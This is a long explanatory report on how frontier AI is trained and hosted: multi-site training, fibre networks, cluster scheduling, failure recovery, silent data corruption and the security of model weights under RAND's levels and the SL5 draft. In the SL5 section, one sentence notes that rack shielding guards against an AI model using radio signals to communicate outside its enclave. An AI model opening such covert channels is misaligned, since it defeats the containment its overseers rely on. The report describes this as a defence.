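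*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each site trains its own copy of the model, and the copies can differ slightly. The method divides the weights into 24 fragments and merges a different one at each step, so every weight is merged once every 24 steps. While the sites keep training, a central program collects the fragments, gives more influence to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the merged version.

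However, the copies are never quite identical, which could make the finished model worse. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was only slightly lower, at 64.1% against 64.4% for conventional training. But these models had at most 12 billion weights. Frontier models can have trillions, and nobody has published a comparable test at that size.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates what it would take to train a model with 72 trillion weights across 23 sites using conventional data parallelism. Together the sites would have 10 GW of power, and 4,800 km of fibre would join them. At two bytes per weight, each update comes to 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). With 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, an exchange takes about 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the light to travel. Each step involves almost five seconds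 of calculation, so the exchanges would lengthen training by at most 5%.

That would need 15 times the bandwidth Guthrie described for Microsoft's whole network. Yet Epoch AI puts the cost at about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters. Getting permits for the cables in many states could be harder than paying for the cables. Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run.

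Labs already train frontier models across more than one cluster, as Google did for the first Gemini and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. But clusters can be next door to each other, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it is unclear how far apart Gemini's sites were. If long-distance training becomes routine, inspectors will find it harder to identify every site involved in a run.

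Training on volunteers' computers over the ordinary internet is much further behind. Home connections typically upload at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such projects are growing about 20-fold a year but are unlikely to gather as much computing power as a frontier lab this decade.

### Who owns the fibre

Telecoms companies such as Lumen and Zayo own much of the long-distance fibre in the US. A cloud company can pay them to carry its data, or it can lease "dark" fibre, strands with no equipment attached, often for about 20 years. With dark fibre, the cloud company installs its own equipment at each end and decides what the strands carry, while the telecoms company usually maintains the cable. Cloud companies also buy fibre outright or pay for new routes. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis,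 told Transformer that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its datacenters.

Groups of telecoms companies used to own most undersea cables, but cloud companies have become some of the largest investors. Microsoft, Meta and the Spanish company Telxius paid for MAREA, a cable between Virginia and Spain. Google owns several cables outright, including Dunant, between the US and France. These cables mostly carry users' requests, ordinary internet traffic and copies of stored data. Training a model across continents with conventional methods would be difficult, because MAREA's entire capacity is about 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what each link in Epoch's imagined network would need.

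A country can therefore have chips and electricity but still depend on foreign companies for its connections. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, argues that a country's control over AI depends partly on its fibre, whatever its laws on data and models. Cruzes works for Ciena, which makes optical network equipment, though he wrote the paper in a personal capacity. The argument is strongest for a country that rents computing abroad. A campus that serves only users in its own country could keep working without undersea cables if its software didn't rely on services in other countries.

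### When a cable is cut

Construction crews often cut cables on land by accident, while fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the damage at sea. Technicians can often repair a land cable within a day, but an undersea repair can take weeks because a ship has to reach the break and lift the cable.

Large datacenters normally have several fibre routes, so one cut rarely disconnects them. Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee separate routes, because their cables may run through the same trench or over the same bridge. A backup route 600 km longer adds only 3 milliseconds each way, which hardly affects data-parallel training. Losing half the bandwidth is worse, because the 0.2-second exchange in the earlier example would take 0.4 seconds.

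If a site lost every outside connection, its GPUs would still have power, cooling and their local network. A training run contained within the site could continue if its data and control software were there too, but engineers elsewhere could no longer monitor it or fix problems. The site couldn't answer outside users, whose requests would have to go to other datacenters. A site kept offline to protect its model weights also can't take part in a training run spread across several sites.

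A conventional run across two sites would stop at the next exchange of updates. Engineers could restart it from a checkpoint at one site, but it would run more slowly with fewer GPUs.

When one site drops out, Google's method lets the others continue. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated frequent hardware failures among 1.2 million chips. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, 88% of the system's capacity went to useful training. The figure for conventional training was 27%, or 58% if it could drop broken chips and continue with the rest. Douillard compares the 88% only with the 27%, which makes the advantage look larger.

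These were simulated chip failures, not fibre cuts. A site cut off from the others could keep training, but its weights would drift further from theirs the longer the cut lasted. When it reconnected, the merged model might gain little from the training the site had done alone.

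## Scheduling work and recovering from failures

Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of GPUs several months, and at that scale something breaks several times a day. Orchestration software chooses the machines for each job, monitors them and restarts the work after a failure, so people rarely have to intervene. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a model it trained with 16,384 GPUs, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only three interruptions in that time needed significant manual work.

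### Getting a job onto the machines

A researcher submits a training job as a short file that lists the program, the data, the number of GPUs and the job's priority. The system checks the researcher's identity, then whether their team is within its quota, the share of the cluster it may use. The job then waits in a queue until the scheduler finds enough free machines.

Many clusters use Kubernetes, open-source software that Google engineers originally created to run services such as websites. It divides work into pods, each containing one or more programs that run together on one machine. According to *Workload-Aware Scheduling in Kubernetes 1.36*, its scheduler traditionally takes pods from a queue one at a time and places each on the best available machine. A website that needs 20 pods and gets 19 still works, but a training job usually can't start until it has all its pods.

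Suppose two training jobs need eight machines each and 12 are free. A scheduler that places one pod at a time might give six machines to each job. Neither job can start, neither releases its machines, and all 12 sit idle. Gang scheduling avoids this by starting a job only when there is room for all of it. Kubernetes (2026) moved its built-in version to beta in September. Operators had previously relied on add-ons such as Kueue.

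The scheduler also tries to put the job on machines that are close together. An early version of another Kubernetes feature can keep a whole job in one availability zone and each part of it in one rack, where the links are fastest.

If an urgent job doesn't fit, the scheduler can stop lower-priority jobs. It first calculates where the urgent job would go if all of them stopped, then keeps as many of them running as it can. The owner of a training job can tell Kubernetes to stop either all of the job's pods or none, since stopping only some would leave the rest waiting for the missing ones.

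Slurm, the main alternative, comes from supercomputing, where a job normally gets all its machines at once. Nvidia says more than half of the 100 fastest supercomputers use it. The company bought Slurm's developer in December 2025 and promised to keep the software open source. Operators can also run Slurm clusters inside Kubernetes using Slinky, a set of tools described in The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm snaffles SchedMD*.

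Slurm doesn't always handle the whole recovery by itself. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, says engineers had to submit a new job by hand each time an error stopped training. They could have queued a follow-up job to start automatically when the first one ended.

Some of the largest companies write their own schedulers. On a public cloud, a customer normally chooses a region, then uploads the training data and runs the job there, even if another region has idle GPUs. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta scheduler that chooses the region for the user. This is easier for Meta because it controls both the data and the machines in every region.

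### Who holds administrator rights

A cluster administrator can stop jobs, change software and add or remove users. When Meta trains on its own machines, its staff have all of these rights, but a lab that rents a cluster shares them with the cloud company.

Anthropic and Amazon both use Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*. AWS runs the control plane, the central software that records what is running and assigns pods to machines. Anthropic adds its own scheduler, Cartographer, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a conference talk.

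One of these clusters can have 100,000 machines, with up to 1.6 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips or 800,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025). Epoch's latest estimate puts New Carlisle at the equivalent of about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so a single cluster could in principle cover the entire campus. Anyone with full rights over that cluster's control plane could then stop every job on the campus.

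A typical division on a rented cluster looks like this, though contracts vary:

| Step | Who usually has administrator rights |
|---|---|
| Opening the account and setting total capacity | Cloud company |
| Identity checks and quotas for researchers | Lab |
| Running the control plane | Cloud company if it manages the service, otherwise the lab |
| Setting priorities and placing jobs | Lab, within the machines it rents |
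| Testing and replacing hardware | Cloud company, though the lab often runs its own tests too |
| Training code, monitoring and checkpoints | Lab |
| Restarting the job | Lab |

### Catching a failure

Before a job starts, the system tests each machine's GPUs, memory and network links. *GUARD* points out that these tests can miss a machine that gives correct results but runs slowly. In measurements over tens of thousands of GPUs, *Holmes* found that unusually slow steps added more to training time than outright failures did.

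*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner handles failures during training. The company's system, ByteRobust, checks network connections every 30 seconds, GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. Without these checks, many faults would show up only when a program timed out after about ten minutes.

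A job that hangs is harder to diagnose because it stops without an error message. ByteRobust compares which line of code each program has reached. Most healthy machines are stuck at the same point, so those stuck elsewhere may be faulty. The system removes every machine in their group. In a job with 9,600 GPUs, that can mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty, but this wastes less GPU time than leaving all the GPUs idle during a longer search.

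Spare machines, already tested and loaded with the right software, take over. ByteDance calculated that four spares would be enough 99% of the time for a job on 1,024 machines. The programs then reconnect, load the latest checkpoint and repeat any steps done since it was saved.

ByteRobust can also undo a researcher's latest code change if that change is a suspected cause of the crash. Engineers keep changing the code during a run, and deliberate stops to change code or data made up 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months. ByteRobust now holds less urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so that a single restart can recover the run and apply the changes.

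Simple remedies resolved most failures across 19 large jobs. Removing a machine as soon as a check failed resolved 33%, retrying resolved 23%, and undoing a code change resolved 9%.

### How often training fails

The Llama 3 figures give a rough failure rate for a larger cluster:

- 54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 interruptions ≈ 3.1 hours between interruptions
- 3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 GPUs ≈ 0.51 hours, or about 30 minutes

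This assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs and that each failure stops the whole job. Wan and colleagues instead say that Meta had a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, but that figure matches the rate for all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which works out to one hardware interruption every four hours.

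Failure rates vary widely in newer reports. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, and a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. The table assumes eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job. Productive time is the share of total time spent on useful training.

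| Training job | GPUs | Time between failures | Same rate at 100,000 GPUs | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | – | – | Up to 97% |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 78 hours | 23 minutes | – |
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new method |

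The 23-minute figure is uncertain because it is based on only 17 failures. Meta's two figures are harder to reconcile. At the smaller job's rate, a 100,000-GPU job would have a failure every 50 minutes, compared with every 18 minutes at the larger job's rate. The larger job may have used newer hardware that engineers had less time to debug, or failures may increase faster than the number of GPUs. Either way, 30 minutes is a reasonable middle estimate.

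### How often to save a checkpoint

When a training job crashes, it loses everything since its last checkpoint. Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after each crash. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The share of time lost is therefore roughly:

- save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × mean time between failures)

The loss is smallest when:

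- interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

If a save stops training for 30 seconds and failures come every 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 1,800) ≈ 329 seconds, or about 5.5 minutes. The job would still lose about 9% of its time to saving and another 9% to repeating work, not counting restart time.

Engineers have therefore tried to shorten the pause in training that each save causes. ByteRobust copies the checkpoint into the server's ordinary memory, and to a second server in a different group, while the GPUs keep calculating. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, each save stopped training for at most 0.04 seconds. With a pause that short and failures every 30 minutes, the formula gives an interval of 12 seconds. Meta's training steps take longer than that, about 20 seconds, so a job like Meta's could save after every step. ByteRobust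 does save after every step, which slowed training by less than 1% in the tests.

A copy in memory disappears if the whole site loses power, so a job also needs copies on permanent storage. Meta normally writes one every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes.

### Restarting 100,000 GPUs

With very large jobs, restarting becomes the main problem. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. Finding replacement machines could take five minutes if no spares were ready. Reconnecting the GPUs took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs, and the first training step could take several minutes. If a job fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 to restart, it trains for 8 minutes out of 18, or 44% of the time.

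Meta's new method divides the GPUs into 10–20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts while the others continue. The returning group copies the current weights from a healthy one and contributes nothing to that step's average, so it finishes the step with the same weights as the other groups.

This cut the delay for the whole job from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80%. In trials with 256 GPUs, it had no significant effect on the quality of the finished model. Meta could not easily repeat that comparison at full size, because it would have had to train a very large model twice.

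### Errors that raise no alarm

Sometimes a GPU computes a wrong result without reporting an error, and training continues with it. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Because GPUs average their results at every step, one wrong result can spread to every copy of the model.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 of these incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about one per 1.9 million. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, and a job with 100,000 would have one every 19 hours. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one every week or two during Gemini's training, which is close to the rate for the smaller job.

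These faults are intermittent. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. Some faults appear only with certain input numbers, so a GPU can pass a general test and then fail on real training data. Error-correcting memory rarely helps, because it protects stored data rather than calculations.

Testing GPUs when they are new isn't enough either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared about a year after the GPUs went into service. Standard tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught about 70%, so the detection rate depends on the test and the faults it has to find.

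The symptoms of faulty hardware can also look like a software bug. Engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks searching correct code for bugs before they suspected the hardware. In one case at Meta, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped to enormous values, and engineers traced the error to one server. Seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

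In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training two small models. Errors in the attention calculations, which determine how much weight each word gets, did the most lasting damage. They had little immediate effect on measured performance, so monitoring for sudden changes would probably miss them.

One way to find a faulty machine is to repeat part of the training on small groups. ByteRobust might divide 24 machines into six groups of four and run the same work on each. It then forms six new groups, with no two machines from the same old group together. The faulty machine is the only one in the failing group both times. This works only if the fault appears in both rounds.

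Lei and colleagues' system checks results during training instead. It compares quick totals that should agree and repeats suspicious calculations when the GPUs would otherwise be idle. It slowed training by 0.86% and missed only one faulty GPU that other checks found.

### Following a request to a copy of the model

Inference is easier to keep running than training because each request needs only one copy of the model. When a user sends a request, the lab's servers check the account and its usage limits. A program called a load balancer then sends the request to a copy with room for it. That copy handles many requests at once, producing each reply a small piece at a time. Some operators use separate GPUs for processing requests and generating replies, and Kubernetes can schedule both groups together.

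The lab normally chooses the model version and sets the usage limits, while the cloud company maintains the machines. If a customer buys access through the cloud company's service, the cloud company also checks the account and may run the load balancer.

Kubernetes' original design suits model serving well. An operator can tell it to keep 200 copies of a model running. If a GPU failure stops one, the load balancer sends requests to the other 199 while Kubernetes starts a replacement. The service loses 0.5% of its capacity until the replacement is running, and users whose requests were on the failed copy may have to wait while another copy restarts their answers.

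Operators can't count on getting a failed machine back quickly. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer.

### Why Colossus 1 could still serve Claude

A site that is awkward for training can therefore work well for inference. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1, which it leases from SpaceX, mainly to raise usage limits for Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, citing the broker Mirae Asset, reports that the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. The site reportedly used only 11% of its computing power, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

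Tom's Hardware blames the mixture of chips. If every GPU gets the same amount of work in a training step, the faster GB200s finish early and wait for the H100s. But this can explain only a small part of the gap. An H200 has the same maximum arithmetic speed as an H100, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic:

- All chips at full speed: 200,000 + 20,000 × 2.5 = 250,000 H100-equivalents
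- All chips at H100 speed: 220,000 H100-equivalents

Waiting for the slower chips would waste 12% of the site's computing power. That would cut a normal 40% utilization to about 35%, not 11%. If the 11% is right at all, the rest of the gap must have other causes, such as network problems, poorly tuned software or idle machines. The headline's claim that the site couldn't train Grok is also too strong, since xAI trained earlier versions of the model there.

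Mixing chip types still makes training harder. NVLink joins 72 GB200s in a rack but usually only eight H100s in a server, so engineers may have to divide the model differently for each type. For inference, Anthropic can run each copy of Claude on one type of chip and send more requests to the faster copies.

### How much AI agents do

Most of the automation that operators have documented is conventional software following fixed rules. For example, ByteRobust removes a machine if one of its GPUs disappears. An earlier system by Hu and colleagues uses a language model to read error logs and help find the cause of a failure. Wan and colleagues point out that it depends on those logs, so it is less useful when a job hangs without writing any.

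Operators have published much less about AI agents that can restart servers or move jobs themselves. Such an agent would need many of the same administrator rights as a human engineer, and a mistake could stop every job in a cluster. Fixed rules already handle most failures within minutes, so agents may be most useful for the rare failures that now take engineers days.

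## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief needs only one copy of a model, and many exist. Every checkpoint that a training run saves is a copy. There are more in permanent storage and, once training ends, on each group of chips that answers users' requests.

The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all the expense, and can run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

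### From the fence to the rack

A typical hyperscale site has a fence, vehicle barriers and guards at the gate. Staff show a badge there and again at the building, where many operators also check a fingerprint, iris or face. Employees often enter the computer halls through an entry trap, a small space between two doors. The second opens only after the first has closed, which stops an intruder from following someone through.

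Inside, cameras cover the aisles and software logs every door opened with a badge. If several companies share a hall, locked cages separate their racks. Employees escort repair crews and other visitors.

Disks need special care because they keep data without power. Operators normally encrypt them, so a thief can't read a stolen disk without its key. When a disk fails or wears out, technicians erase it if they can, then crush or shred it, usually on site. A GPU's memory loses its data when the power goes off, so someone who stole a GPU wouldn't get the weights.

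These measures work better against strangers than against people with a reason to be on site. Drudge Retort's *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, which reposts part of a news article, describes shared sites where short-term local contractors often swap servers. A contractor could plant a spying device or fit an altered part despite the keycards, cameras and logs. A single-tenant campus avoids the risk from other tenants, but contractors still work there.

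Badge records can also be wrong. While Google engineer Linwei Ding was in China, another employee scanned his badge so that he seemed to be at work, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* reports that a US jury later convicted Ding of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers. He began uploading more than a thousand files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not detect unauthorised uploads until December 2023. A fingerprint check would have prevented the false badge scan but not the theft, because Ding needed only a computer and an account to upload the files.

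### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each named for the attackers that it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
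| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and estimated how easily each kind of attacker could carry out each of 38 types of attack. These estimates are rounded averages, and most specialists commented on fewer than half of the attacks.

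In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project working out how labs could reach the top level. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If both accounts are right, the two labs have moved up at most about one level in a year and a half.

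The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. But ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes replies from both companies that did not dispute the rating. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state hackers needed more investment. OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

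On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its model weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

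Misusing a model is much easier than stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks but nobody took any weights. The key let the contractors send requests and read the answers, while the weights stayed on the servers.

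Less is public about the companies that host the models, even though a lab's weights are only as safe as the site that holds them. TIME's *Exclusive Report* covers a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Officials and datacenter operators told Gladstone that, in one attack, intellectual property was stolen from a leading US technology company's AI datacenter.

### What the SL5 draft requires

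The SL5 Task Force published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use access that its government has built up over decades. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though their companies haven't necessarily endorsed it.

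All work on the protected models happens on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network can include offices and several datacenters, joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

Within the network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", along with every system that uses them directly for training or inference. Each enclave has to be in a single physical facility, such as a secure building. Only software that staff have tested and signed can run in an enclave. Researchers write and try out code elsewhere on the isolated network, where experiments designed by AI models also run.

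A lab couldn't use the isolated network to serve ordinary customers, because it has no public connection. The draft is mainly meant for a lab whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. At that stage, using a model internally may be worth more than selling access to it.

Rooms connected to the network follow US intelligence agencies' construction rules. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless safety codes require them. Every entrance has an entry trap. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and the rooms can't contain cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment.

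Electronics also give off faint radio signals that can reveal the data inside them. Shielding around the rooms keeps these signals in, and special power equipment stops outsiders from learning anything from changes in electricity use. Racks in the enclaves need their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. This shielding also guards against an AI model that uses radio signals to communicate with the outside.

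At least two authorised people must be present in these rooms at all times, and sensitive operations on the weights need two people's approval. The draft divides staff into five vetting levels, and only those at the top level can enter without an escort. For the top two levels, the company interviews the employees and people who know them. It rechecks top-level staff every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough against foreign intelligence services and labs may need the government's help.

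Buyers also have to check their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers. They inspect critical parts for tampering, for example with X-rays, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. They hold outside data in a separate area while software, and sometimes people, check it for hidden attacks. No current method reliably catches attacks hidden by a skilled attacker.

### Slowing down the way out

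An attacker may get past all of this, so the draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A hardware device enforces the limit, which means that taking over the software inside doesn't remove it. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte:

- At 1 megabyte per second: 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days
- At 0.1 megabytes per second: 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

Over a 100-gigabit connection, the same file would leave in 80 seconds.

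The limit is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A copy of the model writing 100 words a second produces roughly 600 bytes of text a second, so a connection of 1 megabyte per second could carry the answers of about 1,700 copies at once. Images, video and large data files would need far more bandwidth.

Limiting how fast data can leave a datacenter mostly gives defenders time to notice a theft, so they also have to monitor what leaves. An attacker prepared to work for years could hide the weights in normal traffic and use only a tenth of a 1-megabyte-per-second connection. Stealing 1 terabyte of weights would then take about 116 days, but the theft would be harder to spot.

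Attackers can also speed up the transfer by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, but it cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer time from 116 days to 29. An attacker who controlled ten enclaves could send a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 11.6 days, even at the lower speed. A company with several enclaves would therefore need to limit their combined output. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit because it depends on the size of the model and the threat.

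A bandwidth limit does little to protect the ideas behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a short conversation can reveal some of them. A rival with its own chips might gain more from a few of these ideas than from the weights of a model that will soon be out of date.

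### The conflict with training across sites

Microsoft linked its Wisconsin and Atlanta campuses so they could share a training run. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites can't connect to each other directly over a network. Transfers above the bandwidth limit have to travel on encrypted disks or other physical media.

With conventional methods, a site training a model with five trillion weights has to send about 10 terabytes at every step. At 1 megabyte per second, that would take 116 days, compared with 0.2 seconds on a network as fast as Microsoft's.

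Couriers could carry 10 terabytes in a small case, but they would be too slow for most training. Google's method for training with less communication merges the copies of each weight every 24 steps, or about every eight minutes if a step takes 20 seconds. Merging once a day would let the copies drift apart for 180 times as long. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some reinforcement learning might work with daily deliveries, but they call the idea speculative.

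They ask other experts whether using several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough. If so, a later version could relax the rule. Otherwise, a lab that wanted SL5 might have to train at a single site. Even a single campus could be a problem if each building counts as a separate facility, since large training runs can span several buildings.

### Hiding weights from the host

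Labs usually run their models on another company's machines, and the administrator of an ordinary server can read anything in its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to prevent this. A typical system works as follows:

1. The lab sends the weights to the site in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. As the server starts, its chips calculate a digital fingerprint of the software they load.
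3. A chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The lab checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches software it has approved. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected system can read.
5. The system decrypts the weights inside a protected area, and the model runs there.

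Even a malicious cloud company with full administrator rights can't read the data in that area, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers using this technique to protect both users' data and model weights. The technique lets users check that the host isn't reading their messages and lets labs check that it isn't copying the model.

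The security company Irregular describes attestation as a way to confirm that software won't leak confidential data. That works only if someone has examined the software carefully, because the fingerprint proves only which program is running. A program that the lab approved can still have a flaw that lets an attacker in.

Thiergart and colleagues find several gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation in the GB200 racks, rely on the protected area of an ordinary processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who breaks into that area could therefore get to the GPU. The draft calls for AI chips that protect themselves even if an attacker controls the rest of the server.

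Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop. Someone who can open a server, as a host's technicians can, might probe its wiring or tamper with a chip. Until chips can detect tampering and erase their secrets, operators have to rely on guards and the two-person rule to prevent these attacks.

An attacker could misuse even signed code by running several approved operations in an unusual order so that together they leak data. One research design makes the chip check the order. Another approach combines many small operations into a few larger programs that engineers have verified in advance, though this makes the software more complex. Chip makers need years to add hardware features, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to ask while the chip is still being designed.

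### A simpler design for finished models

RAND's narrower plan, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models. Because they do no training, they don't need constantly changing research code or huge transfers between sites.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and joins some of them with data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. An optical diode can have a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Engineers would also use mathematical proofs to check that the most important components do exactly what their specifications allow.

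RAND says operators could build these sites now with proven technology, while the SL5 draft relies on chip features that don't yet exist. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trial projects. They wouldn't suit a popular, frequently updated chatbot or protect a model during training, when its weights first become worth stealing.

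### The search for a standard

Datacenters follow many security standards, but FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most common ones weren't designed for AI training. They focus on traffic entering and leaving a site, whereas most traffic in a training cluster stays inside the cluster, at speeds that make inspection very hard. They also don't do enough to protect checkpoints or the management network, through which an attacker could reach every machine in a cluster.

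The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has begun to address the lack of security standards for AI datacenters. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft, says that no established standards currently exist. It recommends confidential computing and repeated identity checks for every user, device and program, and says some high-security sites could limit how fast data moves in and out. It also warns that attackers could intercept traffic between sites that train a model together.

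The draft covers only the computing systems. A separate effort will cover buildings, power and cooling controls, staff and supply chains. The draft is meant to help prepare for later guidelines, and it is voluntary for companies outside government.

Several other proposals are further along. The programme for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included CAISI's framework for a datacenter security standard, RAND's standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and AI705, which adapts the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI datacenters. The SL3 standard may matter most in the near term, since OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly only just reached that level, if at all.

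### What waiting costs

Strong security slows research because engineers can't log in from home or quickly try new code on the real weights, and some may have to wait months for vetting. Thiergart argues that US government clearances take too long for the AI industry, which employs many non-citizens. She also thinks that strict limits on who can know what would hurt productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote site.

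The two-person rule also requires more staff. Keeping two people in one room around the clock takes more than eight full-time employees, and Project Clay, the small Texas site, is expected to have only 24 permanent staff in total. Hardware fails several times a day during large training runs, and repairs would take longer because every technician without top-level vetting would need an escort.

If only one lab accepts these burdens, it could fall behind. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial, since only a few months often separate the leading US labs. He put China's lag behind the US at six to 12 months. By that estimate, a theft might save a Chinese lab up to a year, and that time would matter far more if the stolen model could speed up AI research.

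The main reason to start early on security is that buildings and chips take years to develop. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that the datacenters now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the Gladstone study, told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners could never make them secure enough.

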